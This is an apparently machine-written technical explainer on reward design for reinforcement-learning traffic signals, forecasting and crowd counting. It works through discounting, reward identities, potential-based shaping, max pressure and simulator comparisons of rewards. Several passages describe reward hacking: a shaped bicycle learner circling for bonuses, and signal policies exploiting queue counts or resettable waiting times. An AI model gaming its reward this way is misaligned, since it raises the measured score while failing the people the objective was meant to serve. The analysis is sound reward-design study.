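# Reward design and reliability of reinforcement learning in traffic control, forecasting and crowd counting

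## How reinforcement learning is used to control traffic, forecast demand and count crowds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Researchers have used it to control traffic signals, set motorway speed limits, forecast travel demand and journey times, and count people in photographs of crowds. Most of this work has used only simulations and stored data, but a few systems have been used on real roads, including one that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

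The score is called the reward, and someone has to choose it. At a road junction, that means combining what drivers, bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians want into one number that a computer can calculate every few seconds. Training then increases that number, regardless of what it leaves out. Someone also has to build the environment in which the program practises, which for traffic control is nearly always a simulation. A single crossroads illustrates both choices.

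### Phases, minimum green and clearance time

Take a crossroads where a main street meets a side street, in a country that drives on the right. Leaving out right turns, drivers on each of the four approaches can go straight on or turn left, which makes eight movements. Some of them would collide if they ran together. A phase is a set of movements that have green at the same time. (American manuals also use the word for each numbered movement on its own.)

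The standard American way to keep conflicting movements apart is the ring-and-barrier layout. In the version that the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signal Design Manual* (2025) sets out, the eight movements sit in two rows, or rings, with a barrier between the main street and the side street:

| | Main street | Side street |
|---|---|---|
| Ring A | 1 (left turn), then 2 (straight on) | 3 (left turn), then 4 (straight on) |
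| Ring B | 5 (left turn), then 6 (straight on) | 7 (left turn), then 8 (straight on) |

At any moment, one movement from each ring may have green, and the two must be in the same column. That allows four pairs per street, eight in all. On the main street, movements 2 and 6 are the opposing streams of straight-on traffic, and 1 and 5 are the opposing left turns. Pairing 1 with 6 serves everyone arriving from one end of the street, and pairing 2 with 5 serves everyone from the other end. Within a column, the rings can move on separately, so if left turn 1 runs out of cars first, movement 2 can start while movement 5 stays green. At the barrier, both rings must finish together before the other street gets a green.

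Minimum green is the shortest time a green light may last. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older handbook, gives typical values of 7 to 15 seconds for traffic going straight on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes. Where pedestrians have no push button, the green must also last long enough for them to cross. For example, if they need 7 seconds to notice the walk signal and step off the kerb, then 17 seconds to cover 60 feet at 3.5 feet per second, the green must last at least 24 seconds.

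Clearance time is the yellow plus a short red that lets vehicles already in the junction leave. The formula in the same manual gives 5.6 seconds for a junction 70 feet wide with a 30 mph approach on a 4 percent downhill slope. Little traffic gets through in those seconds, so every change of phase takes time away from moving traffic.

### Signals that do not learn

Most traffic signals do not use machine learning, and a learned controller has to outperform them to be worth installing. Fixed-time control follows a plan set in advance, usually with separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between. It needs no detectors, so detector faults cannot affect it. But its plans rely on past traffic data, and they lose about 3 percent of their benefit a year as traffic patterns change, according to the UK Department for Transport's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System*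 (1999).

Actuated control uses detectors, often wire loops under the road surface. Once the minimum green has passed, each arriving vehicle extends the green a little. The green ends when the gap between vehicles grows too long, or when it reaches a set maximum while other road users are waiting. The rule is crude, but it keeps working when a detector fails, because a failed detector normally registers a vehicle as always present and the green runs to its maximum every time.

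Adaptive control goes further and keeps adjusting the timings of a whole group of signals. The British system SCOOT, which Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981), in *SCOOT*, described when it was new, places its detectors at the upstream end of each street. A central computer works out when the vehicles will reach the stop line and how long the queue there will be, then tries small changes to the timings and keeps those that its traffic model predicts will help. The steps are deliberately small: the computer shifts the end of a green by 1 to 4 seconds at a time. Surveys covering 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry found about 12 percent less delay than under up-to-date fixed plans. (Delay is a vehicle's travel time minus the time it would have needed on an empty road.)

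SCATS, an Australian system, sends detector readings to a central computer at the end of every green and, as Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* explains, adjusts each phase's share of green, the length of the full cycle, and the lag between greens at neighbouring junctions. According to its owner's *Who We Are* page, SCATS is used at more than 65,000 junctions in 33 countries. Engineers wrote the models and adjustment rules for both SCOOT and SCATS by hand, without reinforcement learning, so "adaptive" in this field does not mean "learned". The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) reported that the vast majority of American systems used traditional rather than adaptive control, and described traditional control as more than adequate for most places.

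### One decision, with numbers

A reinforcement learning controller follows a policy, a learned rule that turns the controller's observations into actions. Often the rule gives each possible action a probability, which is how the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy. The controller reads the state, a list of numbers describing the junction, then chooses the next signal phase as its action. The traffic responds, the controller receives a reward, and the loop repeats from the new state. One complete run, such as an hour of traffic, is called an episode.

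Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, built this loop for a junction with ten incoming lanes. Their state has 18 numbers: the number of vehicles in each lane and the seconds of green each of the eight movements has had so far (zero if it is red). The action is one of the eight permitted pairs. A filter called an action mask stops the policy from choosing any pair that would cut short a minimum green or jump the barrier.

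A simpler junction, with invented figures, shows what a decision involves. The main street has a green light and no queue, while 8 cars are waiting on the side street. Every ten seconds, 3 more cars arrive on the main street and 1 on the side street. A green light lets up to 5 waiting cars through in ten seconds, but only 2 in the first ten seconds after a change, because clearance takes up the rest of that time. The reward, given every ten seconds, is minus the number of queued cars.

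| After | Keep the main street green | Switch to the side street |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9 queued, reward −9 | 10 queued, reward −10 |
| 20 seconds | 10 queued, reward −10 | 9 queued, reward −9 |
| 30 seconds | 11 queued, reward −11 | 9 queued, reward −9 |

Switching gives a worse next reward than keeping the green, but a better total over half a minute. Training tries to maximize the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, the first three terms add up to −26.9 for keeping the green and −25.4 for switching, so switching wins. With γ at 0.1, they add up to −10.1 and −11.0, so the signal stays as it is and the side street keeps waiting. The two choices tie at exactly 0.5. A discount factor that is too small can therefore produce a signal that never switches, because switching lowers the next reward. Kwesiga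 and colleagues used 0.99, at which a reward a hundred decisions away still counts for 37 percent of its full value.

The program does not have this table, so it has to learn by trial and error. In proximal policy optimization, the method Kwesiga and colleagues used, one neural network (the actor) picks actions while a second (the critic) estimates the discounted sum of future rewards. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate is −90 for the current state and −88 for the state after the switch. If the reward for the step is −10, the switch is worth −10 + 0.9 × (−88) = −89.2, which is 0.8 better than the critic's estimate for the current state. Training then makes switching slightly more likely in similar states, and a cap limits how far any single update can move the policy.

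### Why the training happens in a simulator

Other kinds of machine learning start from examples labelled with the right answers. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* that cities have no such examples for signals, because existing signals follow preset plans and the records hold too little about what a different plan would have done. Someone has to try the different plans, which would take a long time on a real street. Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controller for 5,000 one-hour episodes, equivalent to about seven months of uninterrupted traffic at one crossroads. On a real street, drivers in the early weeks would have dealt with a controller that had learned almost nothing.

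Training therefore takes place in a microscopic simulator, which tracks every vehicle individually and applies rules for how drivers follow the car in front. The open-source simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is a common choice. An interface lets the policy read the number of vehicles in each lane and change the lights while the simulation runs.

Results can depend on the simulator, though. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022), a software library for comparing signal controllers, ran the same methods on the same traffic data in SUMO and in CityFlow, a faster simulator designed for reinforcement learning. The methods performed differently in the two, even after calibration. At least one of the simulators, and quite possibly both, must therefore differ from any given real street in ways that affect the results.

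### Controlling and estimating

A signal controller changes the traffic it observes next. If it holds the main street's green for another ten seconds, the side street's queue is longer in the next state. Speed limits have the same effect, since slowing cars at one point changes the traffic that detectors measure further down the road.

Some programs forecast tomorrow's bus passengers or estimate how many people are standing in a square. They affect passenger or crowd numbers only if someone acts on their output, for example if a planner adds buses or a police commander closes a gate. Reinforcement learning can still be used to train them. The action might be to choose among several forecasting models or to correct a provisional count, and the reward might be minus the error. The environment is then typically a set of stored records with known answers, with no simulated drivers.

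Researchers can test a new forecaster by comparing its predictions with last year's passenger figures, but they cannot test a new signal controller on last year's detector records in the same way, because different signals would have produced different queues. Even for a forecaster, a small error on old data does not show whether the planner does anything useful with the forecast.

Forecasting and control are harder to separate when a forecast feeds a controller directly, as SCOOT's queue predictions do. *Urban Traffic Control*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), mentions other adaptive systems that pass detector data through a short-term forecasting algorithm. An error in such a forecast changes the signals, which changes the traffic that the next forecast starts from.

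### A wrong reward and a wrong world

The true objective is what the designers or the public want, whether or not anyone can measure it during training. For a junction, Wei and colleagues describe it as the safe and efficient movement of vehicles. According to the National Academies manual, engineers should also consider pedestrians, cyclists, lorries, buses and emergency vehicles, and giving priority to one group disadvantages the others. Because these goals don't come as numbers, designers pick a proxy reward, which is a measurable reward used in place of the true objective. For traffic signals, it is usually built from queue length, waiting time or delay.

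The reward in the worked example is minus the number of queued cars, so it leaves out pedestrians. If it included buses, a full bus would count the same as a car with one person in it. Even a sensible quantity can be computed badly. Several studies approximate delay from how far below the speed limit each vehicle is travelling at a given moment, but Mei and colleagues found that this approximation does not reflect the actual delay.

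The second thing to get right is the environment specification, which defines the training world's road layout, demand, driver behaviour, sensors, permitted actions and the point at which an episode ends. The world that Kwesiga and colleagues built has no right turns, and its drivers follow SUMO's default behaviour, which was not calibrated to a real street. It supplies a vehicle count for every lane, which a real junction could get only from video cameras or from vehicles that report their own position. Demand always lies between half the junction's capacity and slightly above all of it. This range is sensible because minimum green times dictate the timing in lighter traffic, and every controller behaves much like a fixed plan in heavier traffic, but a real signal also has to work through the night and the worst jams.

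A policy can fail because its reward is wrong or because its training environment differs from the real one, and these problems need largely different remedies. If the reward is wrong, a more realistic simulator does not help, and more training can do harm. Raising the proxy reward while making the true objective worse is called reward hacking, and researchers have deliberately induced it by training policies on flawed rewards. Even with a correct reward, a policy trained in an unrealistic environment can fail when it meets traffic it never trained on.

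In one simulation experiment, Kwesiga and colleagues found a mild problem that came from the training traffic and another that they attribute to the reward. They trained one policy on a single pattern of demand and tested it on a very different one. Eastbound traffic waited longer than it did under ordinary actuated control. A second policy, trained with the same reward on three patterns, faced the same unfamiliar demand and beat actuated control on most movements, so the first policy's trouble came from its narrow training. However, the second policy gave slightly longer delays than actuated control to two left turns that carried only 60 vehicles an hour each. Kwesiga and colleagues suggest that this happened because the reward adds up delay over all vehicles, and a movement with few vehicles adds little to the total. More varied training traffic would not obviously fix this, and a city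 that cared about those drivers would have to change the reward.

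## What can be shown about a reward before any training

A reward's total over an episode can be calculated by hand, and occasionally the calculation shows that the total measures nothing useful. The neglected left turns in the experiment by Kwesiga and colleagues are a mild example. If the cause they suggest is correct, it was visible in the reward formula before training.

### From vehicle counts to travel time

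Reducing travel time is usually part of a traffic signal's true objective, but travel time is hard to use as a reward. A car's travel time is unknown until the car has left, and by then many signal decisions have affected it. Wei, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that such a late reward is a poor guide to whether any one decision was good. Designers therefore use something they can measure every few seconds. One candidate is the number of vehicles on the road, which has an exact relationship to travel time.

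In this example, a simulation with three cars advances in five-second steps. Each 1 marks a step that a car spends on the road.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Steps on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Car B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Car C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cars present | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The bottom row counts cars at each step and the last column counts steps for each car, so both add up the same eight 1s. Eight steps of five seconds make 40 seconds of travel time between the three cars. In general, if N(t) vehicles are present at step t and each step lasts Δ seconds, then

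Δ × [N(1) + N(2) + … + N(T)] = total time that all vehicles spend in the network.

If the reward is −N(t) at every step, with no discounting, the policy with the highest total reward has the lowest total travel time. It also has the lowest average travel time if the same cars set out at the same times whatever the signals do.

The count N(t) has to include cars waiting to enter the network. When an entry road is full, a simulator holds new arrivals back until there is room, and if N(t) leaves them out, a policy can score well by keeping the entry road blocked. A similar problem arises when each junction has its own controller, which counts only the cars on that junction's approaches. The counts still add up to the network total, but each controller can improve its own score by sending cars to a neighbouring junction that has no room for them.

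Queue length works in much the same way. Each stationary car adds one to the queue at every time step, so the queue lengths add up to the total time cars spend standing still. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) used this argument to justify a reward of minus the total queue length. In its derivation, average travel time equals W/N + l/μ, where W is the total standing time, N is the number of vehicles, l is the length of the road and μ is the speed on an empty road. Since l/μ is fixed, less queueing means a shorter average travel time.

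That holds only if every car is either standing or moving at full speed. The formula treats a car that crawls towards the stop line as undelayed. Zheng and colleagues also make an error in the final step, where they divide the total queue by the length of the period and treat that length as a constant. The period runs until the last vehicle has left, so its length depends on the policy. Suppose one policy clears the traffic in 50 steps with 100 vehicle-steps of queueing, and another takes 80 steps with 120. The slower policy has the shorter average queue (1.5 against 2), although its drivers wait longer. Unless the period is fixed, the total queue is a safe reward but the average is not.

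*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) describes a reward called "time lost" that accounts for slow-moving cars. At each step, every vehicle adds a penalty of Δ × (1 − speed/speed limit), where Δ is the length of the step. Over a whole trip, these penalties add up to the vehicle's delay. The reward has to sum the penalties over every vehicle, because an average over the cars in a lane is the same for one stopped car as for ten.

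Discounting weakens all of these links. With γ at 0.9, a step of waiting twenty decisions from now counts for 12 percent of its full value, so a policy gains by sparing one car a step of waiting now even if eight cars each wait an extra step then. Short episodes also weaken them. If an episode ends after an hour with 40 cars still in the side street, the sum includes their waiting so far but not the rest of their wait.

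Averaging travel time over completed trips can make a worse policy look better, because it leaves out cars that are still waiting. Suppose that under one policy 100 cars all get through in 60 seconds each. Under another, 90 main-street cars get through in 50 seconds each, while 10 side-street cars are still waiting after 600 seconds. The second policy's average over completed trips is 50 seconds, compared with 60 for the first, but its average over all 100 cars is already 105 seconds.

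Zheng and colleagues also tested their reward in the SUMO simulator, on a single junction with a steady 550 vehicles per lane per hour. Their learned controller nearly matched a classical signal-timing formula that is optimal under such traffic. Average travel time was 31.66 seconds when the reward was the negative of queue length, 33.21 seconds with the negative of the number of vehicles, and 105.57 seconds with the negative of delay. The first two results fit the theory, but the third does not, because minimising delay, properly measured, is the same as minimising travel time. Either delay was measured in some other way, or training failed to find the good policy that this reward allows. The paper reports one figure per reward, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell which.

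### Rewarding a change in delay

Many designers reward improvement instead. In *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, Genders and Razavi (2016) rewarded their signal controller according to the change in cumulative delay between one action and the next. The reward was positive when delay fell and negative when it rose. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) has a version based on waiting time. Its reward is W(t) − W(t+1), where W(t) is the waiting time accumulated so far by all vehicles on the roads into the junction at time t. A larger fall in waiting earns a larger reward, and the paper concludes that a controller which maximises the reward will reduce waiting.

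That conclusion is wrong without discounting. One of the two invented policies below lets far more waiting build up before the junction clears.

| | W at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Rewards | Plain total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow policy | 0, 40, 80, 0 | −40, −40, +80 | 0 | −11.2 |
| Quick policy | 0, 10, 10, 0 | −10, 0, +10 | 0 | −1.9 |

In the plain total, every W between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave W(0) − W(T). If every episode starts and ends with an empty junction, all policies score zero.

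Discounting stops the cancellation, because each W comes back one step later at a slightly lower weight. Over a run with no end, provided W stays bounded, the discounted total is

W(0) − (1 − γ) × [W(1) + γW(2) + γ²W(3) + …].

No policy can change W(0), so the best policy minimises the discounted sum of later values of W. The same policy is best under a plain reward of −W(t+1) with the same γ. The original reward therefore works only because of discounting, which also weakens the link between vehicle counts and travel time.

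The meaning of W(0) − W(T) depends on which vehicles' delay W includes. If W covered every vehicle since the start, including those that have left, it could never fall, and W(0) − W(T) would be minus the total delay, which is what a designer wants. If W covers only vehicles still present, a car's delay drops out of W when the car leaves, and the controller regains all the reward it lost while the car waited. The delay in Genders and Razavi's reward can fall, so it must cover only vehicles still present.

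If an episode stops while cars are still waiting, and the training program treats the stop as a true ending with no rewards to come, the total is the same as if W had stayed at its last value forever. At a γ of 0.99, the traffic at the final step then counts 100 times as much as it would at the same step of a longer run.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy alone

The same cancellation lies behind the main theorem on reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Shaping can go badly wrong. One program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and whenever the state changes from s to s′,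 add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In any environment, the best policies stay the same when the added reward is potential-based, meaning that it equals the discounted value of some function at the next state minus its value at the current state. Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy best in some environments, so ruling this out requires knowing more about the environment.

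The proof is another sum in which the middle terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result as G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where G is the discounted total without the extra rewards and G′ is the total with them. The starting state does not depend on the policy, and the term for the final state shrinks to zero in an endless run if Φ is bounded, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop may still earn a positive extra reward. The bicycle rider could therefore collect rewards on parts of a circle, but would gain nothing overall by circling for ever.

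Now let Φ be −W. The shaping term becomes W(t) − γW(t+1), and the change-in-delay reward splits into two parts:

W(t) − W(t+1) = [W(t) − γW(t+1)] − (1 − γ)W(t+1).

The part in square brackets cannot affect which policy is best, so all the useful information is in the last term, the small penalty on W(t+1). If the whole reward were the bracket, with γ where the theorem requires it, every policy would get the same total in an endless run. The bracket is useful as an addition to a reward that already measures the right thing, such as −N(t).

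*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that when training runs in finite episodes, maximising the shaped total is no longer the same as maximising the original, because the final state depends on the policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes Grześ's 2017 remedy of setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. For a traffic signal that trains in one-hour episodes, this means treating W as zero at the end of the hour even if the queues are long. The remedy protects the original reward when the shaping term is added to it. It does not help when a change-in-delay reward is used alone without discounting, because the total is then W(0) for every policy.

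### Max pressure

Max pressure is a fixed rule that involves no learning. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. The rule comes from research on sending data packets through communication networks (Levin, 2023, *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*).

| | Cars upstream | Cars downstream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase A | 12 | 10 | 2 |
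| Phase B | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A rule that serves the longest queue gives green to A. Max pressure gives it to B. (In the full formula, each downstream queue has a weight for the share of traffic heading that way, and each difference is multiplied by the rate at which the movement can discharge.)

B is preferable because A's cars would only join another queue. The mathematical reason is that B lowers the sum of the squared queue lengths. Moving five cars through A changes the queues from 12 and 10 to 7 and 15, which raises the sum from 244 to 274. Moving five cars through B changes the queues from 6 and 0 to 1 and 5, which lowers the sum from 36 to 26. Max pressure picks the phase expected to lower this sum the most, apart from a correction that stays bounded however long the queues get.

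Varaiya used this fact in a theorem published in 2013. It shows that max pressure keeps a network stable, without knowing the demand, whenever demand is strictly below what the network could serve under some signal plan. In Levin's version of the definition, a network is stable if the long-run average number of vehicles in it stays below some finite limit. The proof compares max pressure with a fixed division of green time that gives every movement slightly more capacity than it needs. Under that fixed plan, the sum of squares tends to fall whenever queues are long, and max pressure does at least as well at every step.

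If two conflicting movements can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour, no signal can serve more than 1,800 an hour in total. The theorem does not cover how max pressure behaves when demand exceeds what any signal can serve.

The theorem's model is also much simpler than a real street. Its roads can hold any number of cars, cars waiting to turn never block those going straight on, and changing phase takes no time. The controller needs data on what share of traffic turns each way and how many cars are waiting for each turn, which *Back-pressure traffic signal control* (2014) describes as strong assumptions. In the example above, a downstream road with room for 12 cars and 10 already on it could accept only two more from phase A. The rest of the green would be wasted, and Levin reports that such waste can undo the guarantee. In 2019, Li and Jabari gave a proof for a more realistic model of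 traffic flow, using a different formula that accounts for where the vehicles are along the road.

Wang, Yin and colleagues explain in *Learning the max pressure control for urban traffic networks* that ordinary max pressure loses its stability guarantee when every switch between phases wastes a few seconds, because it does not switch less often as traffic grows. Their modified rule changes phase only when the new phase's pressure exceeds the current one's by a margin that grows with the total queue. They proved that this rule is stable whenever any rule could be.

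Stability guarantees drivers little. A network counts as stable whether it holds 50 vehicles on average or 5,000. Levin notes that the theorem does not cover delay, that a well-chosen fixed plan could achieve the same stability, and that a single movement might wait arbitrarily long for a green light.

### Pressure as a reward

*PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses pressure as the reward for a learned signal controller. For each movement, it takes the difference between upstream and downstream traffic, each measured as a fraction of what the lane can hold. The reward is the negative of the sum of the absolute differences across movements. The abstract describes the design as provably maximising throughput and so minimising travel time. A footnote adds that the two goals coincide "under certain conditions".

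The proof cites the stability theorem for max pressure but doesn't show that it applies to an optimal learned policy. Such a policy picks the action with the highest long-run reward, and the proof doesn't establish that this action also has the greatest pressure, or that queues stay bounded for some other reason. A second theorem, for roads of limited length, assumes that the side streets can hold any number of cars.

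A simple example shows why the missing step matters. If all lanes have the same capacity, the junction with phases A and B starts with a total of 2 + 6 = 8. Sending five cars through A raises it to 14, and sending them through B lowers it to 6, so here the reward favours the same choice as max pressure. But if every road, upstream and downstream, holds 12 cars, all the differences are zero and the controller receives the best possible reward, the same as for an empty junction. On a long street, the jam would still lower the reward at the last junction, where the road ahead is clear, but the controllers in the middle would continue to receive the best possible reward. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) similarly argues that a measure of pressure should reflect absolute traffic conditions rather than relative ones.

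A safer way to use the theorem is to keep max pressure as the controller and let reinforcement learning adjust its settings. Wang and colleagues did this with their switching margin, but their proof does not cover the version they trained, which lets each junction switch on its own. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also uses a max-pressure formula to choose the phase. Reinforcement learning only sets weights inside the formula, and its reward measures the effect on traffic rather than the size of the pressure.

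### Eight checks from research on self-driving cars

No theorem covers most rewards in use, but a designer can still examine them before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. It examines ten of the publications closely, mostly with help from the original researchers.

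| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to behave rather than for results | Clear cases in 13 of 19 publications |
| Wrong preferences | A higher total for an outcome that everyone thinks worse | 7 of the 9 rewards they could calculate |
| Wrong appetite for risk | Too high an accepted rate of disasters | All 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | No blatant case; one car hugged the centre of a race track |
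| Missing attributes | Results that people care about and the reward omits | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result | Example: collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward until training looks good | All 8 publications whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or ending rule | 9 of the 10 studied closely |

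A failure on any of the first four counts as a fault in the reward, and a failure on the others as a warning.

To check preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher total.

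The check on risk adds a third drive, which reaches its destination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −300. Driving that succeeds three times for every crash then averages zero, the same as staying parked. That is one crash every 35 kilometres (three full trips and one half-trip), and the reward would favour driving over staying parked if crashes were even slightly rarer.

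Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could break even while crashing about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply, but they do apply to the other eight.

Researchers have a reason to use mild crash penalties, since the policy drives terribly early in training and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its proper value as driving improves, or that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Either way, the reward used at the end of training reflects the risk that people would accept.

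### One check on a weighted signal reward

The same questions apply to traffic signals, whose rewards often leave out relevant attributes. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found only two with rewards that considered other ways of travelling, such as walking. It also found that combining queue length and waiting time was the second most popular design. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) penalizes both, so its reward is a good candidate for the redundancy check.

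Suppose the reward at each step is minus the sum of two penalties: the queue length and the total time, in steps, that the cars present have waited so far. A car that waits n steps and then leaves adds n in total to the first penalty. It adds 1 + 2 + … + n, or n(n+1)/2, to the second, because each step counts its whole wait so far. Both penalties measure the same waiting, but the second gives long waits more weight.

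Ten drivers who wait 2 steps each incur a total queue penalty of 20, the same as one driver who waits 20 steps. Adding the waiting-time penalty raises the total to 50 for the ten short waits and 230 for the single long one. The two weights therefore set how much worse one long wait is than several short ones, rather than balancing two separate goals as a designer might suppose. A city may well want that, but it should choose the ratio deliberately. Kwesiga and colleagues' reward also penalizes long waits more heavily, since it counts every vehicle's accumulated delay at each step. That ought to have helped the two neglected left turns, though evidently not by enough.

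Even the definition of waiting time can let a policy exploit the reward. Wei and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that some studies measure waiting time from when a car enters the network, while others reset it to zero whenever the car moves. If waiting time resets this way and is added to the penalty at every step, a 20-step wait adds 210 when the car stands still throughout, but only 110 when it creeps forward once in the middle. A policy could therefore lower the penalty by giving a queue just enough green time to creep forward.

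### What the sums leave out

This arithmetic does not predict whether training will succeed. Two rewards can share the same best policy while one is much harder to learn from, which may be what went wrong with the delay reward in Zheng and colleagues' test. The shaping theorem concerns which policy is best and does not guarantee that a program will find it, or find it sooner.

The calculations also take the simulated world as given. The vehicle-count identity is exact for the simulated cars, even if they don't behave like real traffic. On a street where a detector misses one car in five, the identity holds for the true count but not for the count the controller receives.

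Checks that compare outcomes are also limited to the outcomes someone thinks of. A crash or a parked car is easy to think of, but a queue edging forward, which resets the cars' recorded waiting times, is not. Even Knox and colleagues' check for loopholes starts from bad behaviour that a trained policy has already shown. The designers of the bicycle reward could have found its fault in minutes by adding up the bonus for a rider who goes round in circles, if they had thought of circling.

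## Simulator comparisons of reward functions for traffic signals

To measure how much the choice of reward matters, researchers change only the reward, keeping the junction, traffic and learning program fixed, and score every trained policy in the same way. In all the comparisons below, traffic signals were trained by reinforcement learning in simulators and benchmarked against conventional controllers.

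### Twelve rewards at a junction in Greater Manchester

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, by Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, tested twelve reward functions on a SUMO model of a real four-arm junction. They calibrated the model with three and a half months of traffic data but left out pedestrians. The policy's only input was how full each lane had been over the past 12 seconds, which the junction's camera-based sensors could supply. Once the minimum green had passed, the policy chose every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the green or request a switch to the other street. An emulated signal controller enforced the real minimum greens, clearance times and phase order.

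The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted future reward for each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained it ten times with each reward function and tested the best one 100 times at each of three demand levels. The middle level is about the peak demand observed at the junction, and the highest is slightly more than the junction can serve. The table gives the average time in seconds that a vehicle stood still.

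| Reward or controller | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed × estimated demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Minus squared queue | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Minus queue | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Minus time lost | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Minus stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Fall in time lost | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Fall in stopped time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
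| Vehicles served | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first (not learned) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Actuated control (not learned) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

(The table omits three variants. The published figures for one of them, time lost divided by demand, repeat the queue figures digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

Rewarding average speed, scaled by demand, gave the lowest waiting times at every level of demand, but it beat the queue rewards by less than two seconds even in the heaviest traffic. The published scores seem to come from the same tests used to pick the best of ten runs, which favours rewards whose results vary a lot between runs. Repeating the experiment could easily change the order of the top five rows.

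In heavy traffic, a reward of minus stopped time barely beat actuated control, even though stopped time is what the tests measured. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that stopped time depends on what happened earlier, while speeds and queues describe the present moment and so suit the learner better. Average speed should in theory be a poor reward because it ignores how many cars are held up, but it also registers crawling cars, which a queue count misses.

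The discount factor of 0.8 per decision probably mattered too. Decisions could come every 0.6 seconds, so during a long green a reward six seconds away counted for only 11 percent of its full value. A reward based on speed rises as soon as a queue starts to move, but a reward for the number of vehicles served gives a short-sighted policy little reason to change phase, because the next few cars nearly always come soonest from the street that already has green.

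### Rewarding low carbon dioxide emissions

In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) sought to minimise carbon dioxide emissions from traffic. The SUMO simulator estimates each vehicle's emissions, so they could reward a policy directly for reducing them. At their two-phase junction, the policy trained this way improved only during the first simulated hour. A policy trained on average speed ended up with lower emissions than the one trained to reduce them.

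Part of the trouble is that emissions depend on things the signal cannot control, such as how many cars arrive, and that, as with travel time, the effects of a decision show up late. Another likely cause is that engines burn more fuel pulling away than idling. In an invented example, a waiting car emits 1 unit a second while idling and 4 units a second while accelerating for eight seconds. During those eight seconds, a green light looks four times worse than a red one, even though the car has to pull away eventually and holding it at red only adds idling emissions.

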